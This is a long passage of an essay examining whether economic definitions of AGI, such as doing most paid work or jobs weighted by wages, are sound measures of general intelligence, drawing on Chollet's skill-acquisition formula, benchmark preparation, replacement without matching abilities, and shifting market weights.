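Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and could probably have learned other difficult things. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves in humans, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers expected a chess program to need them too. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its methods were useless beyond similar board games.

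This explains why people may be justified when they stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They wrongly thought the task required general intelligence, and they learned from the machine's success that it doesn't. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to its engineers, and thinks the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

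Adding more tasks to a test does not stop developers from preparing a system for it if they know what the tasks are. Chollet makes this criticism of benchmarks that combine many tasks, and it applies equally to a published list of occupations. This criticism conflicts with the argument that the economy is too varied to prepare for. But Chollet shows only that preparation could work in principle, not that anyone could afford to prepare a system for a thousand occupations.

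Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. "System-centric" generalisation means handling situations that are new only to the system, as when a bookkeeping program correctly processes an invoice it has never encountered because a programmer anticipated invoices of that kind. "Developer-aware" generalisation means handling situations that are new to the developers as well, and he wants tests of intelligence to measure this kind.

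### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and how hard it is to generalise. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- The tasks are those within the scope that the tester has chosen. To measure human-like intelligence, the tester would choose tasks that matter to people.
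- Value is the weight the tester gives to doing a task well. Chollet accepts that this is subjective.
- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training. It is 0 if the simplest program that does perfectly in training is also good enough for the test.
- Priors, also from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it started training on the task.
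- Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, compared with the size of the solution. If the system fails to absorb something and has to see it again, it counts again, so experience can exceed 1.

The full formula also averages over possible courses of training, so a system that only sometimes learns a task gets a lower score. Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures information by the length of the shortest program, so testers could only estimate it. If the shortest program that can do a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 900 bits to specify that program, the system's priors for the task are 0.1.

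Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well from the same lessons. Value and skill are both 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and each system has priors of 0.1. One system absorbs most lessons the first time, so its experience is 0.4 and its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. The other needs many repetitions, so its experience is 1.4 and its score is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. By Chollet's measure, the first is three times as intelligent as the second, even though they end up with the same skill.

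An economic definition in effect keeps only the skill and the value, which it measures by wages, so it would rate these two systems as equal.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The objection to economic tests depends only on this weaker claim, because if the ability to learn is even a part of general intelligence, a test that does not account for preparation can pass a system that lacks that ability.

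### Two routes to the same jobs

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) draws a similar contrast between two ways of building AI that can do many things. In what he calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a very general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no training specific to them because it draws on what it learned elsewhere. His examples are GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of a text and could then do other language tasks.

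Ngo expected the task-based approach to make a lot of progress in fields with plenty of data. He thought it would be hard to apply to jobs like running a company, which combine many kinds of tasks and where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

Suppose two systems, A and B, took these two routes, and each can do 900 of the 1,000 jobs in an economic test. A tester then gives both systems 50 new tasks, with 20 examples of each. A can do none of them, and B can do 45. A's makers then collect 10,000 examples of each task, or 500,000 in all, and retrain A on them. A can now do 45 of the new tasks too.

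| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done, out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| New tasks done after 20 examples of each, out of 50 | 0 | 45 |
| New tasks done after A has had 10,000 examples of each, out of 50 | 45 | 45 |

An economic test that ignores preparation gives A and B the same score both before the new tasks arrive and after A is retrained. But A needed 500 times as many examples as B, and if another 50 tasks appeared, A would presumably fail them all until its makers retrained it again.

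Even a tester who updated the list of jobs promptly might overlook the difference between A and B. If each new task counts as one more job, A's score before retraining is 900 out of 1,050, or 86%, and B's is 945 out of 1,050, or 90%, so the two systems look similar in ability. The difference becomes obvious only if the tester reports the new tasks separately and counts the examples.

### Does varied training produce generality?

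The example assumes that learning 900 jobs taught A nothing useful for the other tasks. A defender of economic tests could reply that any real system would learn something useful for them, and that broad training is how a system becomes general. Many jobs involve reading instructions, planning, and checking one's own work, so a system trained on enough of them would probably learn these skills in a form it could use elsewhere.

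Ngo made a similar point in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argues that there is "a continuous spectrum between pattern-memorisation and general intelligence", and that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must at some point start to understand them at a higher level of abstraction. If he is right, A might gradually turn into B as its makers add more jobs.

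Recent experiments support this reply to some extent. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. Its pass rate on new tasks at the same simulated company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside benchmarks it had not trained on.

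Some habits these tasks require are also useful elsewhere. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders in November. Its search returned ten results, the maximum, and went back only to November 18, but the model treated the list as complete. An agent that learned to check whether such a list is complete could avoid the same mistake with many other databases.

But the largest outside gain was on another customer service benchmark for a retailer, which is a fairly similar job. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which makes such training environments and so benefits if people believe they teach general skills.

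*SEAL* (2026) trained models to use software tools and then tested them with tools not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, raised average scores by only about one point. A method that changed the training environment along with the agent raised them two to four times as much. In the best case, a small model's success rate on retail tasks rose from 16.7% to 26.3%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

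Researchers disagree about what makes training carry over to new tasks. Mehta and colleagues credit realistic workflows, among other things, but *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that realism was not a main factor. Models trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than models trained on more realistic household tasks. According to this study, the amount of information in an environment and the complexity of the planning it requires matter more. If so, training on real jobs may not be the best way to make a system general, and a system trained mostly on puzzles might learn a new job faster than one trained on hundreds of other jobs.

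Training a model on one kind of task can also make it worse at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared one model's solutions before and after training. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. They propose that training makes a model favour the strategies that worked on the training problems. This helps with new tasks that call for the same strategies but hurts with tasks that need others, so success on the training tasks did not reliably predict success elsewhere.

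Developers can also directly train a model's ability to learn. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained a small model on sequences of four related tasks so that it could apply what it learned from earlier tasks to later ones. The model did better on the later tasks, including when the sequences were longer and the tasks harder. The study presents preliminary evidence that this ability carries over to kinds of tasks that were not in the model's training. Acquiring its generality through training would not make such a system any less general.

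None of these experiments comes close to B's 45 new tasks out of 50. They probably understate what broad training can do, because they are much smaller than the training that produces a leading model. GPT-2 almost always failed crowd workers' tasks when it had only the instructions, but a few years later ChatGPT could label text from instructions better than crowd workers could. Today's models are therefore more general than A, but transfer is so unpredictable that a system's ability to do a long list of jobs doesn't show that it could learn the next one.

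### Training for occupations

Meanwhile, developers have begun to train models on the kinds of work that economic benchmarks test. In *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers started with 65 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had a language model produce 20,000 practice tasks in four steps:

1. The model searched the web for real documents from the occupation.
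2. It invented a request from an employer, any missing files, and a marking scheme with about 42 criteria on average.
3. An AI agent attempted the task.
4. If the agent lost marks because of a contradiction in the task or a mistake in the marking scheme, the model repaired it. It discarded tasks that still had such defects after three rounds.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate a larger one's solutions. On GDPval, the small model's Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between models' work, rose from 1053 to 1352. On the standard Elo scale, the trained model would beat the original about 85% of the time. Its success rate on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in law, consulting and investment banking, rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. The GDPval rating kept rising as the researchers increased the number of practice tasks from 5,000 to 20,000.

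This could be the kind of preparation that produced A, or the model could have learned to work better in general. Some evidence supports the second explanation. After training, the model took about twice as many steps on two of the three benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues think it was checking its work more. But their main results do not separate the 65 occupations from others. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the improvement depended on practising the right jobs.

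Other developers are doing similar things. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes an agent trained partly on more than a thousand simulated professional workflows, which its developers expanded from a few dozen tasks to prepare it for the sort of work in Agents' Last Exam. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) uses occupations' tasks and wages to choose which physical actions to simulate for robots. An economic test may therefore guide what developers train on, even if they never see its questions.

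This weakens the argument from variety, because developers do not have to write every practice task by hand if a language model can produce 20,000 of them. Developers have not covered the whole economy this way, and a job can involve much more than these tasks do. Still, passing a broad economic test is weaker evidence of generality than it would have been when experts had to write every practice task.

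### People come prepared too

People also bring earlier preparation to a new task, so it may seem unfair to count a machine's training against it. A new employee who learns to process invoices from 20 examples can already read, count and use a computer, and knows what a company is. Thirteen years of school at 1,000 hours a year is 13,000 hours of preparation, in addition to what evolution and culture provided.

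Chollet thinks people are born with assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, and that these assumptions make them learn so quickly. To compare people and machines fairly, he wants tests that rely only on this inborn knowledge. A test based on jobs could hardly do that, since most paid work depends on language and schooling.

Preparation does not disqualify a system, as the reply says, but preparing for life in general is different from preparing for a particular task. The new employee did not learn about this company's invoices at school, and humans did not evolve to use spreadsheets. Chollet compares human intelligence to the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna but can climb Mount Everest or swim across a lake. His formula also treats the two kinds of preparation differently, because it counts only information relevant to the task.

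A language model's early training on a wide range of text is somewhat like a person's schooling. Training A on the 10,000 examples it needs for each task is more like rehearsing the answers to one exam. Much vocational training falls between the two. No surgeon learns to operate from 20 examples, so people would also fail a test that required learning every job from that few. The tester should instead compare how much practice a machine and a person with a general education need to learn the same job.

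### If retraining is cheap

An employer may not care how many examples a system needs. At $1 per example, teaching A the 50 new tasks costs $500,000 and teaching B costs $1,000. If a language model can generate examples for a cent each, A's cost falls to $5,000. If retraining also takes only a day, most companies would regard A and B as equally useful. *Sage-A1.5* identifies the supply of good practice tasks as a bigger constraint on training agents than the model itself, so producing such tasks more cheaply could make a large practical difference.

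This is a good reason for forecasters to ignore the difference between A and B on common tasks, but a weaker one on rare tasks. If a company does something once a month, it will take 833 years to collect 10,000 real examples, whereas B could start with less than two years of records. Someone could simulate the task, but they would first have to know what the difficult cases look like and how to recognise good work.

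It also matters who does the retraining. If people have to notice that A is failing, work out what the new task is, produce the examples and check the results, much of the adaptability belongs to them. If A can do all of this itself, it makes more sense to describe A and its training tools together as a general but inefficient learner. MIRI's reply about an AGI that could train itself for any vocational exam describes such a system.

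*WorkGenesis* is an intermediate case because language models found the documents, wrote the tasks and marked the work, but people designed the process, chose the occupations and decided to train a new model. A tester would need to say in advance whether the system being tested includes its developers. Chollet notes that his two kinds of generalisation are the same if the developers count as part of the system.

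### Giving up on generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping generality as a goal and measuring how quickly AI adapts. They argue that even humans are not general. People, they say, are good at what evolution made important and don't notice how much else they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only in comparison with other people, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

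Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this view in a debate in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

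Chollet had already accepted most of this. He calls human intelligence general only within the range of tasks that people can experience. The word "general" may therefore be a poor choice, but economic tests still have the same problem, because A and B differ in how easily they learn new tasks within that range.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In a table of definitions, they classify the one from OpenAI's Charter as "Not Assessable", because a tester would need "an ever growing set of tasks". In another entry, they cite the same wording from a different paper and call it inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks.

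The first criticism goes too far. A tester can draw a random sample of the work people do in a given year and estimate what share of that work a system can do. The sample cannot show how the system would handle jobs that do not exist yet. To judge that, the tester would have to see it learn.

Their replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. Measuring speed avoids giving credit for skills that developers prepared in advance, but choosing the tasks remains a problem. Tasks that humans cannot do must have "utility", which the paper does not define, though it names economic value as one possible criterion. A tester could therefore end up weighting tasks by money again.

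Speed is also different from the efficiency that Chollet measures. Suppose system A learns a task overnight from 10,000 generated examples, while system B takes a week to learn it from 20. Which one is more adaptable depends on whether we measure time or the number of examples. An employer in a hurry would choose A, but the number of examples is a better guide to what each system could do with a task for which little data exists.

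Goldfeder and colleagues also give a reason to expect false passes. They argue that with limited resources, a system built for one purpose will usually beat one that has to do everything, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. If this holds for most jobs, the first machines to outperform people at most paid work might be a large collection of specialists. Whether it could learn a new job would then depend on how easily its makers could add another specialist.

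### What a test must control for

To distinguish A from B, a tester needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as the system. These can come from Ng's hidden assignments, newly posted types of crowd work, or added occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, 83 tasks that cover 36 occupations missing from GDPval and use documents dated 2026. A model that finished training in 2025 cannot have seen those documents.

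But a new occupation does not always bring a new kind of task. A purchasing manager's spreadsheet may look much like an accountant's. Tasks also stop being new once they are public, because developers can train on them or on thousands of imitations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of benchmarks meant to measure general learning, because these too become targets in a competition for the top score. A tester would need new tasks for each round.

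The tester also has to count examples. One way is to test the system after 0, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 examples of each task and report every score. A and B would have very different learning curves even if their final scores were the same. People with no experience of the job could take the same test to show how many examples a human needs.

Controlling for familiarity with the format also helps. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model the same preparation before comparing them. They first trained each model on one question with its answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its answer matched the one it gave most often. Before this preparation, versions of a model with special training in mathematics scored 27 percentage points higher on average than the original.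 Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although a few of these versions kept an advantage. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning had come from familiarity with the task.

Unfamiliarity can also cause false fails. In the same study, models did badly on a medical diagnosis test without this preparation, but were about as accurate as doctors with it. Giving every system the same preparation helps only if the amount is small, though. If A and B both get 10,000 examples of each task, they score alike, and the tester can't tell how efficiently either one learns.

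Finally, the developers have to disclose what the system trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of 23 had published results on public tests without adequately reporting how much of the test data was in the training data. It recommends that developers release either the training data or statistics on the overlap.

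For an economic test, even zero overlap between the training data and the test questions would not be enough, because a system can train on thousands of imitation tasks without seeing any of the questions. Developers would also have to report which occupations and kinds of task they had trained the system on, and how many examples of each they had used, for B as well as A. If B's developers had trained it on 10,000 tasks very similar to the 50 new ones, its success after 20 examples would be no better evidence of general intelligence than A's success after retraining.

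## When do economic value and intelligence come apart?

Narrow preparation is only one reason economic success can be a poor guide to a machine's intelligence. A machine can also replace a worker without being able to do what the worker did. And a capable machine may generate no income because the law bars its use, it costs too much, or nobody pays for what it does well.

### Replacing workers without matching them

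Word processors largely displaced typists without having to feed paper into a typewriter or change its ribbon. They also couldn't do some things typists could, such as give a frank opinion of a letter. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Davis uses this example to show that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A computer can therefore replace workers without having their abilities.

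Suppose ten managers dictate their letters to four typists. The company buys word processors, and the managers, who can now correct a mistake without retyping the page, start writing their own letters. Four of the 14 jobs have disappeared, so someone who measured machines by the jobs they replaced would give the word processor a score of 29%. But the word processor cannot do any of the four jobs, because a manager still has to type each letter.

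A company can also change the work to suit the machine. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and its program can read only the 200 that use a standard form. Clerks handle the rest. If the company then makes all its suppliers use that form, the program handles all 1,000 and the clerks lose their jobs, although the program's code has not changed. Davis notes that an AI system with no common sense can still be useful in a workplace where people give it only inputs it can handle and catch its worst errors. Many of his examples of such errors come from GPT-3 and are out of date, but his argument about replacement does not depend on them.

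Newman answered worries about cheap machines by saying that quick, poor work is preferred to better work in relatively few jobs. That answer does not apply to reorganised work, because the result need not be poor. For example, the letters that managers wrote on word processors may have been as good as those typists produced.

Testers can avoid most false passes of this kind by giving the machine the job as it stands, with the same messy invoices and the same colleagues. Mann's economic Turing test does this, since the employer thinks the agent might be a person, and so does the drop-in remote worker standard. Employment statistics do not, because a job that a manager abolished counts the same as one that a machine learned. Nilsson's wording, "the capability to automate them", does not specify whether the job must stay the same, and engineers often automate a job by redesigning it.

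Davis also warns against the opposite inference, that if an AI system scores poorly on a test designed for people, the people who do well on that test will keep their jobs. Employers compared typists by their speed and errors per page, for example, but neither measure applies to a word processor.

### Able machines without jobs

A surgeon who moves to a country that does not recognise her licence may end up driving a taxi and earning less, though she is as skilled as before. Similar barriers could prevent a capable machine from being used for work it can do.

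Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that OpenAI's definition cannot be applied to an AI system by itself, because whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work is "a property of the state of the world". For example, they say society should not and will not let AI systems run large medical experiments on people, so no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. They expect similar bottlenecks in virtually every job, and call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at work.

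They are right about replacement, but a tester can still learn a lot about ability. Human researchers need permission for their experiments too. A tester could ask an AI system and several researchers to each design a trial, send every design to the same ethics committee, and have the same staff run the approved ones. This would leave out part of the job, but it would show whose designs were better.

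*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends counting a system as AGI if it can do the required tasks, even if no one has deployed it. It argues that deployment brings in legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to capability. Aguilera Briones replies that, without deployment, it is hard to determine whether AI could feasibly do a job. Narayanan and Kapoor agree because they doubt that anyone can build a realistic simulation of a workplace. Supervised trials would be a reasonable compromise. Hospitals already assess trainee surgeons this way before letting them operate alone.

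**Liability.** A machine can lose a job to a less reliable person because of who pays for mistakes. Suppose a human accountant makes a $100,000 mistake once every 10 years and has insurance against it, while an AI system makes such a mistake once every 20 years but no insurer will cover the loss. A small firm that could not survive a $100,000 loss might sensibly hire the human.

Some definitions of AGI, like the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), set a limit on cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses a definition that requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Under this definition, a system that could do everything at twice the cost of a human would become AGI if the price of computing halved, without gaining any new abilities.

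The same system can replace workers at a large company but not at a small one, because of what it costs to set up and maintain. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses figures from an IBM project that applied deep learning to forecasting. In 2024 dollars, the project cost about $2.14 million to set up and $295,000 a year to maintain, mostly in pay for engineers and other experts. Over five years, ignoring interest, this comes to about $723,000 a year. If each worker costs $60,000 a year, the system pays for itself only when it replaces at least 13 of them. It would therefore be worth buying for a chain with 100 such workers but not for a firm with five.

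Set-up cost has some connection with generality, but the price of chips and electricity does not. A system that can learn a new job from a few written instructions needs less engineering than one that specialists must rebuild for each client, so it will usually be cheaper to introduce.

A paralysed person can be as intelligent as anyone else but could not do most manual jobs. An AI without a body has the same limitation. In the imaginary economy of 100 workers described earlier, shop assistants and home care workers need bodies, so such an AI could do at most the work of the developers, accountants and paralegals. That is 61% of the work by wages but only 30% by number of workers. If an AGI must be able to do half of all work, an AI without a body, however intelligent, could pass only if work is weighted by wages.

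Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, and they expect the same of AI. Patel, who thinks an AI worker could settle into a company within minutes, expects much faster adoption. Newman expects a delay between when AI can do a job and when it replaces the workers who do it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that delay could last decades.

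*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI could technically perform from the share that companies hand over to it after considering cost, profit and other obstacles. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose AI can do 80% of all tasks, it is cheaper than people at 60%, law and liability permit it to do 45%, and employers have so far given it 10%. If AGI is defined as AI that does "most" work, this AI qualifies by the first two figures but not by the other two.

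### Abilities nobody pays for

Two neighbours each look after their own children without pay. If they looked after each other's children instead and each paid the other $30,000 a year, the economy would gain two jobs and $60,000 in annual wages, but the work and the abilities it takes would be almost the same. Under an economic definition that counts only paid work, a machine's ability to look after children would count only in the second case.

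Much of what people use their general intelligence for is unpaid. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who sees human flexibility in everyday activities such as navigating a neighbourhood, raising children and managing household money. He contrasts these with the abilities of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates.

Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities without a well-defined economic value. They accept that economic measures may capture these abilities indirectly, because creativity can produce books that sell and emotional intelligence can help someone run a company. But such measures capture them very unevenly, because comforting a dying friend may take as much emotional intelligence as being a successful chief executive, yet it is unpaid.

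Childhood is an even clearer case. A child learns how objects behave and how people treat one another by interacting with them, as Davis notes, and within a few years also learns to speak. No employer pays for any of this. A machine that could learn everything a child learns by age six, from as little experience, would fail every economic test, since six-year-olds cannot do most jobs. Many researchers would still consider it a great advance in general intelligence, and after another 15 years of learning it might be able to do most jobs. An economic test would miss this ability to learn until the machine had acquired skills that employers pay for.

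Some abilities are important because they are dangerous. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* points out that designing nanobots to wipe out life is not an economically useful task, and that its cost hardly matters because someone would need to do it only once. A system with this ability might have no effect on employment statistics before it was used.

### Could any human pass?

Requiring an AI to do "most jobs" may also set the bar too high for a test of human-level intelligence. In a partly fictional dialogue about AGI published online, a professor proposes that an AI able to replace humans in more than half of all jobs is definitely an AGI. The author objects that no one could do more than half of all jobs, let alone better than the average worker in each. A machine with only human-level general intelligence would therefore fail the test, though a superintelligence would pass.

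The professor says only that passing the test would be enough for AGI, so the objection applies only to people who use the same test to define AGI.

A reader who disagreed with the dialogue's author thought that, if they understood all human languages, they could learn to do any one of more than half of human jobs with perhaps three weeks of training, and that many others on the site could too. Many people work as cashiers, administrative staff or assembly line workers, and these jobs are not very hard to learn. Another reader replied that this was probably true of the jobs held by half of all people, but not of half of all distinct occupations.

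We can see how much this matters in the economy of 100 workers by comparing Ledger, the imaginary system that can do only software development and accounting, with a person who can learn to be a shop assistant or a home care worker but could not learn the three office jobs.

| | Share of workers | Share of occupations | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 25% | 40% | 56% |
| Person | 70% | 40% | 39% |

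If the test requires doing more than half of all jobs, counted by workers, the person passes and Ledger fails. If the tester counts by wages, the results are reversed. If every occupation counts equally, both fail.

Three weeks of training might be enough to do a job acceptably, which is all that Nilsson required. It is less likely to make someone better than the people who already do the job, as OpenAI's Charter requires. About half the workers in any job are worse at it than the median worker, so about half of all people would fail a test of beating the median, even in their own occupations. The objection that no human could pass is therefore strong against the Charter and definitions that count occupations, but weak against a test that counts workers, accepts ordinary work and allows time to learn.

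Morris and colleagues propose a scale of AGI levels and place OpenAI's threshold at "Exceptional AGI", well above ordinary human ability. This is two levels above "Competent AGI", which they consider the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Even this level is probably beyond any one person, because the comparison for each task is only with adults who have the relevant skill. Someone would have to translate as well as the median translator, keep accounts as well as the median accountant, and match the median practitioner in most other cognitive skills.

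One defence of such high bars is that "human level" can refer to humanity as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues describe the target of their Remote Labor Index (RLI) as "an aggregate of diverse human specializations and skills", in contrast to tests that compare AI with one well-educated person. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. This standard makes sense for forecasting employment, since employers can hire a different specialist for each job. But a system that fails such a test may still have a wider range of abilities than any human, so its failure does not show that it is below human level as most people would understand the term.

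### When the weights move

If a tester weights tasks by their current market value, a machine's own success can lower its score. Suppose an economy consists of writing worth 60 and care worth 40. A machine takes over all the writing, so it does 60% of the work by value. Competition then cuts the price of writing by 90%, while people buy as much of it as before. Writing is now worth 6, and the machine's share is 6 ÷ (6 + 40), or 13%. The machine writes as well as it did before, but it no longer meets a definition of AGI that requires "most economically valuable work".

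The machine's share then depends on how people spend the money they save. Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" because they expect automated tasks to fall in value and people to move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over. If people spend the 54 they saved on more care at the same price, the machine's share falls to 6%. If they instead buy ten times as much writing, the share returns to 60%.

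The price of work that machines cannot do can also rise. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's argument that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In the example, if the price of care rose by half, care would be worth 60 and the machine's share would be 9%.

Economists commonly correct for changing prices by valuing everything at the prices of one base year. The table shows how this affects the machine's share.

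| | Share at current prices | Share at original prices |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes over writing | 60% | 60% |
| Writing becomes 90% cheaper, same volume | 13% | 60% |
| People spend the savings on care | 6% | 39% |
| People buy ten times as much writing instead | 60% | 94% |

Fixing the prices keeps the share from moving until people buy more care or more writing. In the last row, the share reaches 94% because a large amount of cheap writing is counted at its old, high price. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) described a similar problem with its own statistics in 1997. Output tends to grow fastest for goods that are getting cheaper, so old prices give these goods too much weight and increasingly overstate growth in later years.

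To keep the score at 60%, the tester has to fix the amounts of work as well as their prices. The RLI does this by using a fixed collection of projects and calculating "dollars earned" from the human professionals' fees. A fall in the price of AI work doesn't affect this score, which makes it closer to a measure of ability. A second measure, "autoflation", shows how much money that ability saves. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole collection falls if a buyer chooses the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, for each project. In the example of writing and care, the machine's dollars earned stay at 60. If its work at first costs as much as a human's, autoflation is 0%. After the price cut, the whole collection costs 46 instead of 100, so autoflation is 54%.

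Some forecasters use the jobs that existed in a particular year. Aguilera Briones cites a threshold of automating more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, judged by whether automation is feasible, not whether employers have adopted it. This keeps the target fixed, but the choice of year still affects the result. If a tester chose the year after writing became cheap, the machine's score would stay at 13%. A fixed list also becomes less relevant as new jobs appear, and updating it makes the score move again.

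Tests based on economic growth can also miss a huge gain in ability, because the gain may have only a small effect on output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Suppose that making a product takes ten one-hour tasks, done one after another. A machine that does one of the tasks ten times as fast as a person cuts the total from 10 hours to 9.1. A machine that does it a thousand times as fast saves only about six more minutes.

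Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which includes weak links and is based on US economic history, automation makes growth accelerate, but very slowly. If they are right, someone who waits for a jump in growth before calling a system AGI could still be waiting long after the system can do most tasks.

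### Whose values set the weights?

Fixing the weights stops them from changing, but does not justify basing them on wages. In the economy of 100 workers, a developer earns five times as much as a home care worker, so a test weighted by wages gives one developer as much weight as five carers. Like the prices of microtasks, wages are a poor guide to how much intelligence a job takes, because they depend partly on how much buyers can afford and how many people can do the job.

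Economic theories differ on what creates value. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* assumes that only human labour creates new value, while AI systems reorganise production and make it cheaper. On that assumption, a machine that did all the world's work would create no new value.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that defining AGI by economic value is a value judgement, though the definition can make it look like a technical matter. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes behaviour and evaluates it, as "health" does. In their view, OpenAI's definition assumes that work without economic value is less valuable, and Nilsson's employment test and Suleyman's $1 million test reflect similar values.

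This criticism does not apply to everyone who uses such a definition. A forecaster may leave unpaid care out of a prediction about unemployment without thinking that care is worth less. But when people treat the same figure as a measure of intelligence, it leaves out abilities that have no price, whatever the forecaster thinks of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues took the criticism further in 2025, objecting that adopting economic definitions as research goals reduces complex scientific, engineering and social questions to economic metrics.

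The usual defence is that every definition of AGI involves such a choice, and *Unsocial Intelligence* itself gives evidence for this. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which gives mental work priority over manual work. Chollet limits the relevant tasks to those within human experience. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, so a machine that was very good at filling the world with paperclips could score very highly. Others might think intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think people with different values can reasonably disagree about these choices, so they do not regard them as flaws. They describe OpenAI's definition as perhaps the most explicit about its values.

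The defence shows that economic definitions are not uniquely biased, but some ways of weighting tasks still suit a given purpose better than others. Weighting tasks by market value is sensible for predicting changes in the wage bill. A claim about general intelligence needs a different justification, because a task's price can fall by 90% without the task becoming any easier.

More evidence about a machine will not settle a disagreement about how to weight different kinds of work. Suppose an economy consists only of writing and care work, and two testers agree that a machine can do all of the writing and none of the care. One tester weights the work by market value and gives the machine 60%, because writing makes up 60% of the total value. The other weights it by hours and gives the machine 30%, because writing takes 30 of every 100 hours worked.

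Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart want the people AI will affect, not only the experts who build it, to help make such choices. They doubt publishing the reasons for a definition would be enough, because outsiders often cannot work out what a technical choice implies. Reporting both 60% and 30% would make this choice easier to understand.

Davis recommends looking for a system's strengths and weaknesses instead of giving it a score between 0 and 100. A tester could then report that the machine writes as well as a professional but cannot care for people, without assigning an economic value to either ability. But anyone who wants to decide whether the machine is AGI still has to decide how much that inability counts.

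## Do other tests of general intelligence give the same verdict?

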